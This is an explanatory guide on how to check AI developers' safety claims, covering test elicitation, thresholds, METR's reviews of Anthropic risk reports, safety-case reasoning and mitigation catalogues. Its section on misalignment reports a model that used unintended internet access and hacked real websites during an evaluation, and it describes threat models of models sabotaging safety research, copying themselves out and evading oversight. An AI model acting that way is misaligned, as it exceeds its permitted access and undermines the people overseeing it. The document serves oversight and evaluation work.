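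Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman accepts that there may be a good reason for the gap but thinks Anthropic should have explained it. Meta's model did not turn out to be dangerous, although Meta's tests hadn't shown that. Stein-Perlman admits cherry-picking the examples, because too little information is public for a systematic study. The examples show how large the effect of elicitation can be, but not how often developers get elicitation wrong.

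The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If a model succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Which figure better reflects the risk depends on the harm. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again, so it makes sense to count several attempts. A novice with ten different sets of instructions for growing a pathogen may be unable to tell which one is correct, so the single-attempt figure may be closer to the real risk.

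A model's tools can affect its result as much as the number of attempts it gets. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to speed up a piece of low-level code. Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190 times with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need a little under eight hours to match the first result and more than 40 hours to match the second.

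Such details are easy to lose when someone repeats the score. hugobowne's summary of the later Mythos Preview card lists a speedup of 399 times for Mythos Preview and 190 times for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already done better than 399 with the experimental scaffold, but these two figures alone make the newer model look twice as good.

### Thresholds

A developer that doesn't set a threshold before a test can decide afterwards that whatever score it got was low enough. OpenAI's safety framework defines "High" capabilities as ones that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). This definition describes a kind of harm but doesn't specify what test score would meet it. OpenAI has also set "indicative thresholds" for internal use, but Reed and colleagues would like it to publish more of them.

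Stein-Perlman found that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not fully explain how their test results supported their safety conclusions. OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities because they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been sufficient. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests about weapons without saying what scores would have worried it. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

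A developer can also keep a threshold after it has stopped being useful. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that one set of biology questions was no longer valid for ruling out danger because the model scored too well. For Claude 4, it reported that its models scored below the threshold on the same questions and didn't mention the earlier statement. A checker can catch this by comparing the new model's card with the previous one.

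By February 2026, Anthropic was describing its tests more fully. In the Opus 4.6 card, most tests of research ability have separate headings for the rationale, the threshold and the result, and Anthropic states which evidence its conclusion rests on. The card is still inconsistent in places. Anthropic calls one suite of research tasks "load-bearing" for its assessment, but under the next heading says the suite is no longer useful for ruling anything out. The first statement may be left over from an earlier card.

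### Why a low score would mean safety

Most of these tests can support a conclusion in only one direction. Anthropic reasoned that consistent success in certain hacking challenges was probably a minimum requirement for helping with real attacks. If that is right, a model that fails them can't help much, but the developer needs other evidence to decide whether a model that passes can. Testers call a test saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule out a capability.

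OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. It described the first as "reaching saturation", and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. Stein-Perlman objects that the report doesn't explain why OpenAI thinks they couldn't. The results don't contradict OpenAI's conclusion, because expert-level answers to written questions don't prove that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work. On the five-grade scale, the claim that o3 lacked the ability is unsupported.

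Readers can miss this problem if the developer doesn't report how well people do on the test. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the six results, the model was ahead on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. Their comparison improves on Google DeepMind's, but it also needs checking. It is unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they took the harder version and the model took the easier one.

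A comparison with another model is weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which might have had dangerous biological abilities. But as Stein-Perlman notes, a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

### What published reports leave out

Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, then all three authors settled the disagreements and asked the companies for comments.

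For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. The equivalent figures were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria were not even partly met by any report. In particular, Reed and colleagues found no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used 33 private questions about biological weapons, and without an example a reader can't tell whether the questions test recall of facts or the ability to plan.

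The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting is becoming more detailed. Each report included something useful that the others lacked, so developers could improve by copying one another.

The *Audit Cards* study covered more reports but addressed broader questions. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 20 reports described the evaluators' resources or access to the model, all minimally. Only three gave any details of how the developer had chosen or paid the evaluators, and those details tended to concern the people who took the tests for comparison. Four mentioned peer review or another quality check before publication. None specified what changes to the model would make the results out of date, which is a serious gap when developers reuse results from older models, as Anthropic did with the weapons-planning trial.

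Developers have reasons for leaving things out. Anthropic (2025) explained that it redacted parts of its pilot risk report because some passages would increase the risk of misuse and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. METR and Anthropic's technical staff could read the full text. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may also worry that test questions will end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. A report writer told Staufer and colleagues that evaluators run out of time or believe that the technical details are enough to show the quality of their work.

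These reasons justify some omissions better than others. A question about a specific pathogen could help an attacker, but the developer can remove the pathogen's name and publish the rest. Elicitation methods may have commercial value. But an attacker or competitor would probably gain little from knowing that a threshold was 0.6, or that the model had one attempt at each task. If a developer withholds such details without explanation, the checker should ask for them.

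A developer can let an outside group read material that has to stay secret and confirm in public that the testing followed good practice. STREAM gives credit for this. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Authors who can't publish their evidence would show it to confidential reviewers. If that is impossible, they could still mention the claim as context, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. The same rule would work for a system card. When the evidence for a critical claim is graded "cannot be checked", the conclusion that depends on it should be weaker.

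### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

METR applied all of these checks to one argument when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report. The section covers AI systems automating research and development (R&D), which could speed up progress so much that people lose control of it. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Since Anthropic treats AI research as an early indicator for other fields, it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

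Most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support the first claim. Opus 4.6 had saturated one suite of research tasks. It scored 0.613 on another, just above the 0.6 threshold at which Anthropic would stop using that suite to rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer had set the threshold by judgement. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its 16-person survey about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

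At first, eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the five who said it was likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, so Anthropic contacted all five. In the system card, Anthropic reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" thought the model met the threshold as Anthropic had defined it.

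A checker who traced that sentence back to the system card would have found the five people, but only someone with access to Anthropic's correspondence could have found that one of them had never directly answered. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the report as it stood, which listed this as a significant issue, and an updated review that took into account the corrections METR expected. METR also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest", because the survey had asked about modest improvements to the model's tools and the report had left that word out.

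The survey is still too weak after the count is corrected, because its most sceptical option covered any chance below 50%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge the model's abilities accurately, because its own trials had shown that people often misjudge how AI affects their work.

The survey had no threshold set in advance either. Anthropic wrote that it would broadly expect "many affirmative responses" if a model had reached the level of concern. Five of the 16 first answers were affirmative, but the card does not specify whether five counts as many.

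METR rated the small sample as a minor issue. By the formula for a clean sample, if 15 randomly chosen employees all answer no, up to about 18% of the staff could still think otherwise. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic picked people from a range of roles instead of sampling at random. It also limits how many employees hold an opinion, not the chance that the opinion is wrong. METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers, because they could see from the title and opening line what decision it would inform, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

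Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. And progress could speed up dangerously without full automation, for example if AI systems ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR graded five claims, paraphrased here, in its updated review. "Rigour" means whether the reasoning supports the claim, and "information" means whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly.

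| Claim | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
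| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |

The second and third rows show that METR was unsure about a step in the argument but agreed with the conclusion. It could agree because it relied mostly on its own tests and the model's record in public use. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

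The outside evidence also affected the severity ratings. METR reserves "critical" for issues that make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion, and it rated no issue critical. Without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some issues critical. METR's written objections are therefore a better guide than its labels to whether a report supports its own conclusion. On the five-grade scale, the sentence about the 16 participants is partly supported, because it needs a correction for the person who didn't answer. The claim that the risk is very low is unsupported by the survey.

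Some of the outside evidence in METR's April review came from months of public use after Anthropic released the model in February. That evidence can reassure a reviewer, but it can't justify the release decision because it didn't exist yet. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, though it requested no redactions.

### What changed in later reports

The tests became less useful as models improved. According to hugobowne, Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in Anthropic's automated research suite. Anthropic still concluded in April 2026 that the model could not substitute for its researchers, especially senior ones, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

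By August, Anthropic's threshold had changed to whether AI had doubled the pace of progress compared with the time before AI assistance, according to *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. This partly addresses METR's objection about acceleration without full automation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace.

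Checking whether AI has doubled researchers' pace requires an estimate of how fast the same researchers would now be working without AI, which nobody can observe directly. In February, Anthropic had only "low confidence" in its estimate that progress had been steady over the previous year. A checker would need to know how Anthropic measured the current pace, how it estimated the pace without AI, and how far the result was from double.

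The risk rating also needs checking. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low", with less conviction than before. But in February, Anthropic's summary rated this risk "very low", and the detailed section used both terms. Someone who relied on the blog post would not know that the rating might have gone up.

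## Checking the argument of a safety case

METR reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research and agreed with its conclusion, but was unsure about one of the steps leading to it. Such steps need checking as well as the evidence, because accurate evidence can still lead to a false conclusion. They are easier to check in a safety case than in most documents, because a safety case states which claims depend on which.

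### From the top claim to the evidence

Safety engineers often write safety cases in one of two notations. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a document or result that backs a claim, and an argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has similar parts, but claims are called "goals", arguments "strategies" and items of evidence "solutions". A GSN diagram also has separate symbols for context and assumptions.

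Here is a small invented case in GSN's terms, for an insurance company's AI agent called Alder:

- Goal 1: Alder will not delete a customer's records unless a member of staff approves.
- Context: Alder as installed at this company.
- Strategy: deal separately with each route by which Alder could delete a record.
- Assumption: the database tool and Alder's own code are the only routes.
  - Goal 2: The database tool blocks any deletion that staff have not approved. Solution: a log of 2,000 unapproved attempts, all blocked.
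  - Goal 3: Code that Alder writes cannot reach the database. Solution: a network test report from March.

The checker asks three questions about this structure:

1. Is the evidence real?
2. Is it about this claim?
3. If all the subclaims are true, is that enough to make the claim above them true?

Suppose the log and the report both exist and contain what the case says they do, and the log is about the right claim. But the company moved its database to new servers in May, so the March report describes a different installation. Goal 3 is only partly supported until someone repeats the test.

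To answer the third question, the checker supposes that Goals 2 and 3 are both true and looks for a way that Goal 1 could still be false. In this case, Alder can restore an old backup, which overwrites any newer records. The mistake is the assumption that the other two goals are enough, which has no evidence behind it and is easy to miss. A checker can catch such mistakes by giving each link its own row in the claim register, for example "Goals 2 and 3 together establish Goal 1".

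A diagram shows where the links are, but someone still has to think of the backup. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that safety cases in extended versions of GSN, which add more detail to the diagram, quickly become unwieldy and hard to read. It also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to make an argument look more rigorous than it is.

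### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, completed the year before. In *The Nimrod Review*, an independent inquiry for the British government, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE Systems, an aerospace company, wrote the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the safety case did not identify catastrophic fire risks from a hot-air duct and from a modification for in-flight refuelling. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have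 identified these risks and prevented the accident.

The authors had plenty of time and money for the Nimrod safety case, taking nearly four years and spending more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Nimrod review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as a "documentary rather than analytical exercise". The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe a safety case's top claim have little reason to look for hazards that would refute it.

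The 30-year record was real but weak evidence about fires. Even if no Nimrod had ever had a fire of this kind, 30 clean years would be compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 9.5% of such a fire somewhere in the fleet. This is the same calculation as for a clean sample of 30 citations, with every year taken as equally risky.

The aircraft had also changed during those years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the loss. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the aircraft had flown with all three flaws for only about 12 years. Even 12 years without an incident would be consistent with a yearly chance of one of up to about 22%, and the review found earlier incidents that should have served as warnings.

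Later accounts of Nimrod vary, so anyone who cites it should check the review itself. Risktec writes that the safety case took four years after new regulations in 2002, but the review dates the work from April 2001 to March 2005. Risktec also reports that the review found fuel overflow during refuelling to be the "most likely" cause of the fire. The abstract of a speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto a hot pipe, without the qualifier "most likely".

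"Safe anyway" is one of several kinds of bad reasoning that a checker can learn to recognise. The examples in this table are about Alder.

| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on past success | The system or its surroundings have changed, or the record is too short. | "Last year's version never deleted a record." |
| Arguing from silence | Finding no problem means little if the search would probably have missed it. | "No customer has complained", when customers can't see their records. |
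| Circular reasoning | The argument assumes what it should establish. | "The deletions in the log must be logging errors, because the tool blocks deletions." |
| Going from parts to the whole | Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. | "Alder is safe and the billing agent is safe, so they can share a database." |
| Changing a word's meaning | A key term means one thing in the evidence and another in the conclusion. | "Alder passed every safety test, so it is safe." |

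### Writing down the defeaters

A defeater for a safety case often starts with "unless". Gohar and colleagues give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". They note that researchers class defeaters as logical, evidence-based or contextual. The case for Alder could have all three. The backups are a logical defeater, because they invalidate the inference from the subclaims to the goal, and the new servers are a contextual one. If the testers had left failed tests out of the log, that would be an evidence-based defeater.

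Engineers record defeaters inconsistently, so a later reviewer often can't tell who raised a doubt or why the team dismissed it. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for good records. From these they designed the Defeater Card, a one-page form which asks:

- what claim or evidence the defeater affects, and how someone found it
- why it matters, and what assumptions lie behind it
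- who examined it, and what expertise they had
- when it arises
- where in the system, and under what conditions, it applies
- how the team will deal with it, and what risk will remain.

The form also has fields for a version number, a date and a status such as "open" or "mitigated". Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", and they hope the questions will make people explain how the failure would happen.

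One of their sample cards challenges a claim that a drone reliably detects nearby hazards. The drone combines data from radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft. When these disagree, the drone can switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The safety case had been based on the assumption that several sensors would be more reliable than one, but combining them can make the errors worse if a sensor is badly calibrated.

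The card makes the problem much clearer, but it also needs checking. The main remedy, to stop the camera from pointing near the sun, should help with glare but does nothing about radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause. The card also reports that evasive manoeuvres came more than 1.5 seconds late on two of eight flights, and counts this as breaking a two-second limit. It doesn't explain how a delay of 1.6 seconds, for example, would break that limit.

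Gohar and colleagues have filled in the cards for very different systems. They present two case studies, one on the drone and one on a program made of DNA molecules, and have published 12 more cards covering seven systems. They have not yet done a user study, so nobody knows whether the cards help reviewers find more errors or whether they are worth the extra work. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", where a team documents many minor defeaters and leaves out the serious ones.

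Someone checking a safety document can use this idea without adopting the whole form. For each critical claim, they can record in the register the strongest defeater they can think of, what evidence would settle it, and whether the document contains that evidence.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is laid out much like a safety case. It is about the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could, on its own initiative, use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The section covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2.

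Anthropic avoids the term "safety case". In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman explains that in other fields the term tends to imply rigorous methods and decades of experience with failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. The three questions still apply because Anthropic reasons from numbered subclaims to a conclusion.

The argument divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. The other two are unknown and severe, meaning that they could contribute to one of the catastrophes Anthropic is worried about. Of these, pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind *i*, the argument multiplies three quantities, and then it adds up the results:

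risk = Σ *pᵢ* × *hᵢ* × *uᵢ*

Here *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the harm to expect if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic supports the small size of these quantities with the following claims:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Harm that nobody prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated (Claim 5) |
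| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Catastrophic harm is somewhat likely to be mitigated (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated (Claim 5) |

Every case of misalignment is either known or unknown and, in this scheme, either pervasive or not. As thezvi points out, this makes the formula true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in the estimates.

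The sum is complete only if it includes every important way for a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight, such as sabotaging safety research and copying itself to outside computers, and Claim 7 is that this threat modelling is sufficient. thezvi disagrees, because preparing for eight listed dangers shows little about how a developer would cope with a ninth. A fairer test would be a danger Anthropic had not thought about when it designed its defences. A checker should therefore test Claim 7 by trying to add to the list, as with Alder's backups.

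Reviewers can also check whether the overall risk rating is consistent with the ratings for individual risks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low". But Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than one of the risks it includes. The two statements are consistent only if "low" in Claim 8 means "low or less".

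### When several weak findings make a strong one

Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", rests on four subclaims, none of which goes that far:

| Subclaim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Anthropic saw no such misalignment in earlier models that it trained in similar ways. | "Unlikely" |
| 3.2 | When Anthropic deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. | "Somewhat unlikely" |
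| 3.3 | If training had produced this misalignment, signs of it would probably have appeared during training. | "Somewhat unlikely" |
| 3.4 | The alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour, gave Anthropic many chances to find it. | "Unlikely" |

Several weak findings can add up to strong evidence. Their combined strength depends on how much each finding should change a reader's mind and whether the findings are independent.

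The standard way to combine findings is to multiply odds:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a finding is the chance of getting it if the model is misaligned, divided by the chance of getting it if the model is not. If an assessment comes out clean for every well-aligned model and for one in three misaligned models, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If the assessment would come out clean either way, the ratio is 1 and the result provides no evidence about whether the model is misaligned.

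Suppose the odds of misalignment before any testing are 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), and three findings each have a likelihood ratio of 1/3. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

| How the findings are related | Odds after all three | Chance of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/108 | 0.9% |
| They share a possible blind spot | 1/4 × 0.116 ≈ 1/35 | 2.8% |
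| All three repeat one finding | 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 | 7.7% |

The tests are "independent" here only if, were the model misaligned, one test missing the misalignment would not make the others more likely to miss it. Three teams could work separately and still not meet this condition, for example if they all judged the model by its written reasoning and the model had left its real plans out of that reasoning.

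The middle row shows how much a small overlap matters when a misaligned model has a 10% chance of being able to fool all three tests. Otherwise, each test independently misses it 26% of the time, which keeps each finding's likelihood ratio at about 1/3. The chance that all three tests miss a misaligned model is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.26³, or about 0.116. Adding more tests with the same blind spot would help very little, because the chance of misalignment would stay above 2.4% however many came out clean.

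Anthropic's four subclaims seem to share a weakness, since each depends to some extent on the idea that Anthropic would have noticed any serious misalignment. That idea depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning an ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. A checker should therefore spend more time on Claim 1 than on any of the four subclaims.

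The claim that Anthropic would have noticed has at least one defeater. thezvi points out that a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an Anthropic evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review of past records, prompted by serious failures at OpenAI. This shows that Anthropic can miss serious misbehaviour that nobody has tried to hide, though it doesn't show that the models can hide their intentions.

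The wording of the subclaims causes another problem. A phrase such as "unlikely given our alignment assessment" describes the probability after the assessment, not a likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader takes "unlikely" to mean a 20% chance. If they started at 20%, the assessment changed nothing, and four such findings would leave the chance at 20%. If they started at 50%, each finding would have a likelihood ratio of 1/4, and four independent ones would bring the chance down to about 0.4%. The checker can't tell which case is closer to the truth unless Anthropic gives its starting estimate.

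An estimate of the risk made before any testing can matter more than the tests. In a blog post by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, the author argues that current alignment assessments aren't critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely, before any test, to cause a catastrophe. Someone who agrees could accept Anthropic's conclusion with only weak support from Claim 3. They should then give that prior estimate as their reason, so that others can dispute it.

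Claims in a chain combine differently, because every step has to hold. Part of Claim 5 is a chain. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try something harmful several times, that some attempts would probably happen where Anthropic was watching, that Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and that it would then probably prevent the catastrophe. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 41% (0.8⁴). To reach 80% overall, each step would need about 95%. Four "likely" steps may therefore not support a "likely" conclusion, so a checker should work out whether subclaims are separate reasons for a conclusion or successive steps towards it.

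### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight, so they could judge the reasoning more easily than the tests behind it.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

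As with automated research, METR accepted the conclusion for different reasons from the developer's. In the formula, limited capabilities reduce the harm a misaligned model could do but give no reason to think that misalignment is rare, so METR's agreement about the overall risk doesn't support the words "very unlikely" in Claim 3. That agreement may also not last, because a more capable model could be as well aligned as Mythos 5 and still pose a much greater risk.

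Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the likelihood ratios are close to 1, and even a long list of reassuring findings should hardly change anyone's mind. Because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a checker with only the public text would probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

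### Claims too vague to check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that checking such arguments may be premature, because AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but presents these views as personal.

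Cotra would rather have companies and outside investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could form their own views. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which is hard when they publish only an overall verdict. Cotra concedes that full openness isn't practical. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face investigation but did not publish its prompts or code.

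The objection applies only partly to the August report. Anthropic defines its main terms and numbers its claims, so a reader can see that Claim 3 depends on Claim 1 and that Claim 8 limits the overall rating. The strength of the claims is much harder to check. thezvi doubts that there is any strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium" risk. Without one, two people could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether it supports the rating. On the five-grade scale, such a rating should often be graded "cannot be checked", even if Anthropic published every document behind it.

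A developer could make some of these claims precise enough to test. Subclaim 3.4 might become "Our alignment assessment detects severe pervasive misalignment in at least two-thirds of models that have it." If well-aligned models always pass, that would imply a likelihood ratio of 1/3 or lower for a clean result. To test the claim, one team could train 30 models to be misaligned and mix them with ordinary ones, and a second team could run the assessment without knowing which were which. If the second team missed 20 of the 30, the developer would have to withdraw the claim. A good result would be less conclusive, because models trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident.

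## Checking pages that describe mitigations

Anthropic's argument about misalignment depends partly on its safeguards. Readers often find claims about safeguards outside a safety case, in a catalogue or on a developer's web page. These sources may give only a statement that a safeguard works and a reference, and the checker has to find out how much of the statement the reference supports.

### What a reference has to show

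A developer can claim on a mitigation page that a safeguard exists, that it is in use, or that it reduces a harm by some amount. These claims need different evidence, as in these invented examples:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| "There are filters that detect jailbreaks." | Published code, or a paper describing such a filter | A proposal that someone should build one |
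| "We run the filter on all our models." | A dated inspection by outsiders, or at least a dated statement that names the models | A paper about the filter by the developer's researchers |
| "The filter cuts successful jailbreaks by 75%." | A test of the same model with and without the filter | A description of how the filter works |

Writers often combine such claims in one sentence with a single reference at the end. For example, the sentence "Many companies use input filters, which sharply reduce jailbreaks" might cite a filter's user manual. The manual shows that the filter exists, but not how many companies use it or how much it reduced their jailbreaks.

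Most mitigation pages also assume that the harm is a real risk for the system in question. This is harder to check because the harm may never have happened. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches the web for evidence about such claims, for example that unfair discrimination is a risk for a car's voice commands. The paper points out that two equally informed experts can disagree about such a claim, because their judgment depends partly on which harms they choose to consider.

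Their tool gives the verdict "contradicting" when the evidence contradicts a claim and also when there is too little evidence either way. A checker using the five-grade scale would give these two cases different grades. The tool also rejected the risk that a model for forecasting house prices would perform badly, because it had found papers about very accurate models. The description of the model came from a real incident in which the property company Zillow closed a division because its price predictions were inaccurate. The accuracy of other models was not evidence about Zillow's.

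### What the catalogues cite

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The July 2026 version has 37 mitigations, and 32 of them have no references. The other five have a total of 20 references to guides, product documentation and papers on methods. For example, the entry on guardrails, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, cites pages by Microsoft, NVIDIA and others as examples of how to build them. Those pages can support a claim that such tools exist. MITRE doesn't use any of the 20 references to support a figure on how well a mitigation works.

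MITRE does describe some effects in words. According to one entry, limiting queries "can increase the time and cost" of certain attacks, though it may not stop attacks that need few queries. This is probably correct. An author could cite the entry to show that MITRE recommends query limits, but not to show that they prevent model theft.

Each attack in the catalogue has a maturity rating of "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", but the mitigations have no such rating. One that distinguished between proposed, deployed and tested mitigations would help readers.

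Dates and links also need checking. MITRE's entry on model alignment has a last-modified date of 31 July 2025 but cites papers from May and June 2026, so the year is probably a typo. In the guardrails entry, a link labelled as the logging mitigation goes to the guidelines mitigation.

The MIT AI Risk Mitigation Database is much larger. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted its 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They included only items that met their definition of a mitigation, "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". They state that they did not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how mitigations affect one another, so despite the wording of the definition, a mitigation's inclusion in the database is not evidence that it works.

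An entry in this database is evidence that someone proposed the mitigation, not that anyone uses it, since the 13 documents include a California bill and a draft EU code of practice. Four of the documents don't link their mitigations to particular risks, so a checker is left unsure what a test of effectiveness should measure.

The number of entries on a topic is also a poor guide to its importance. Testing and auditing has 127 entries and model alignment has nine, but 373 of the 831 entries come from two government documents, so the totals partly reflect how finely two agencies divided up their advice. Saeri and colleagues warn that these counts don't necessarily reflect importance or adoption. They also found that people use "red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, for quite different activities. Readers can therefore check a claim like "We red-team our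 models" only if it comes with a description of who did what.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* calls the project's database "comprehensive." This is an overclaim because the researchers did not search systematically and left out documents in other languages.

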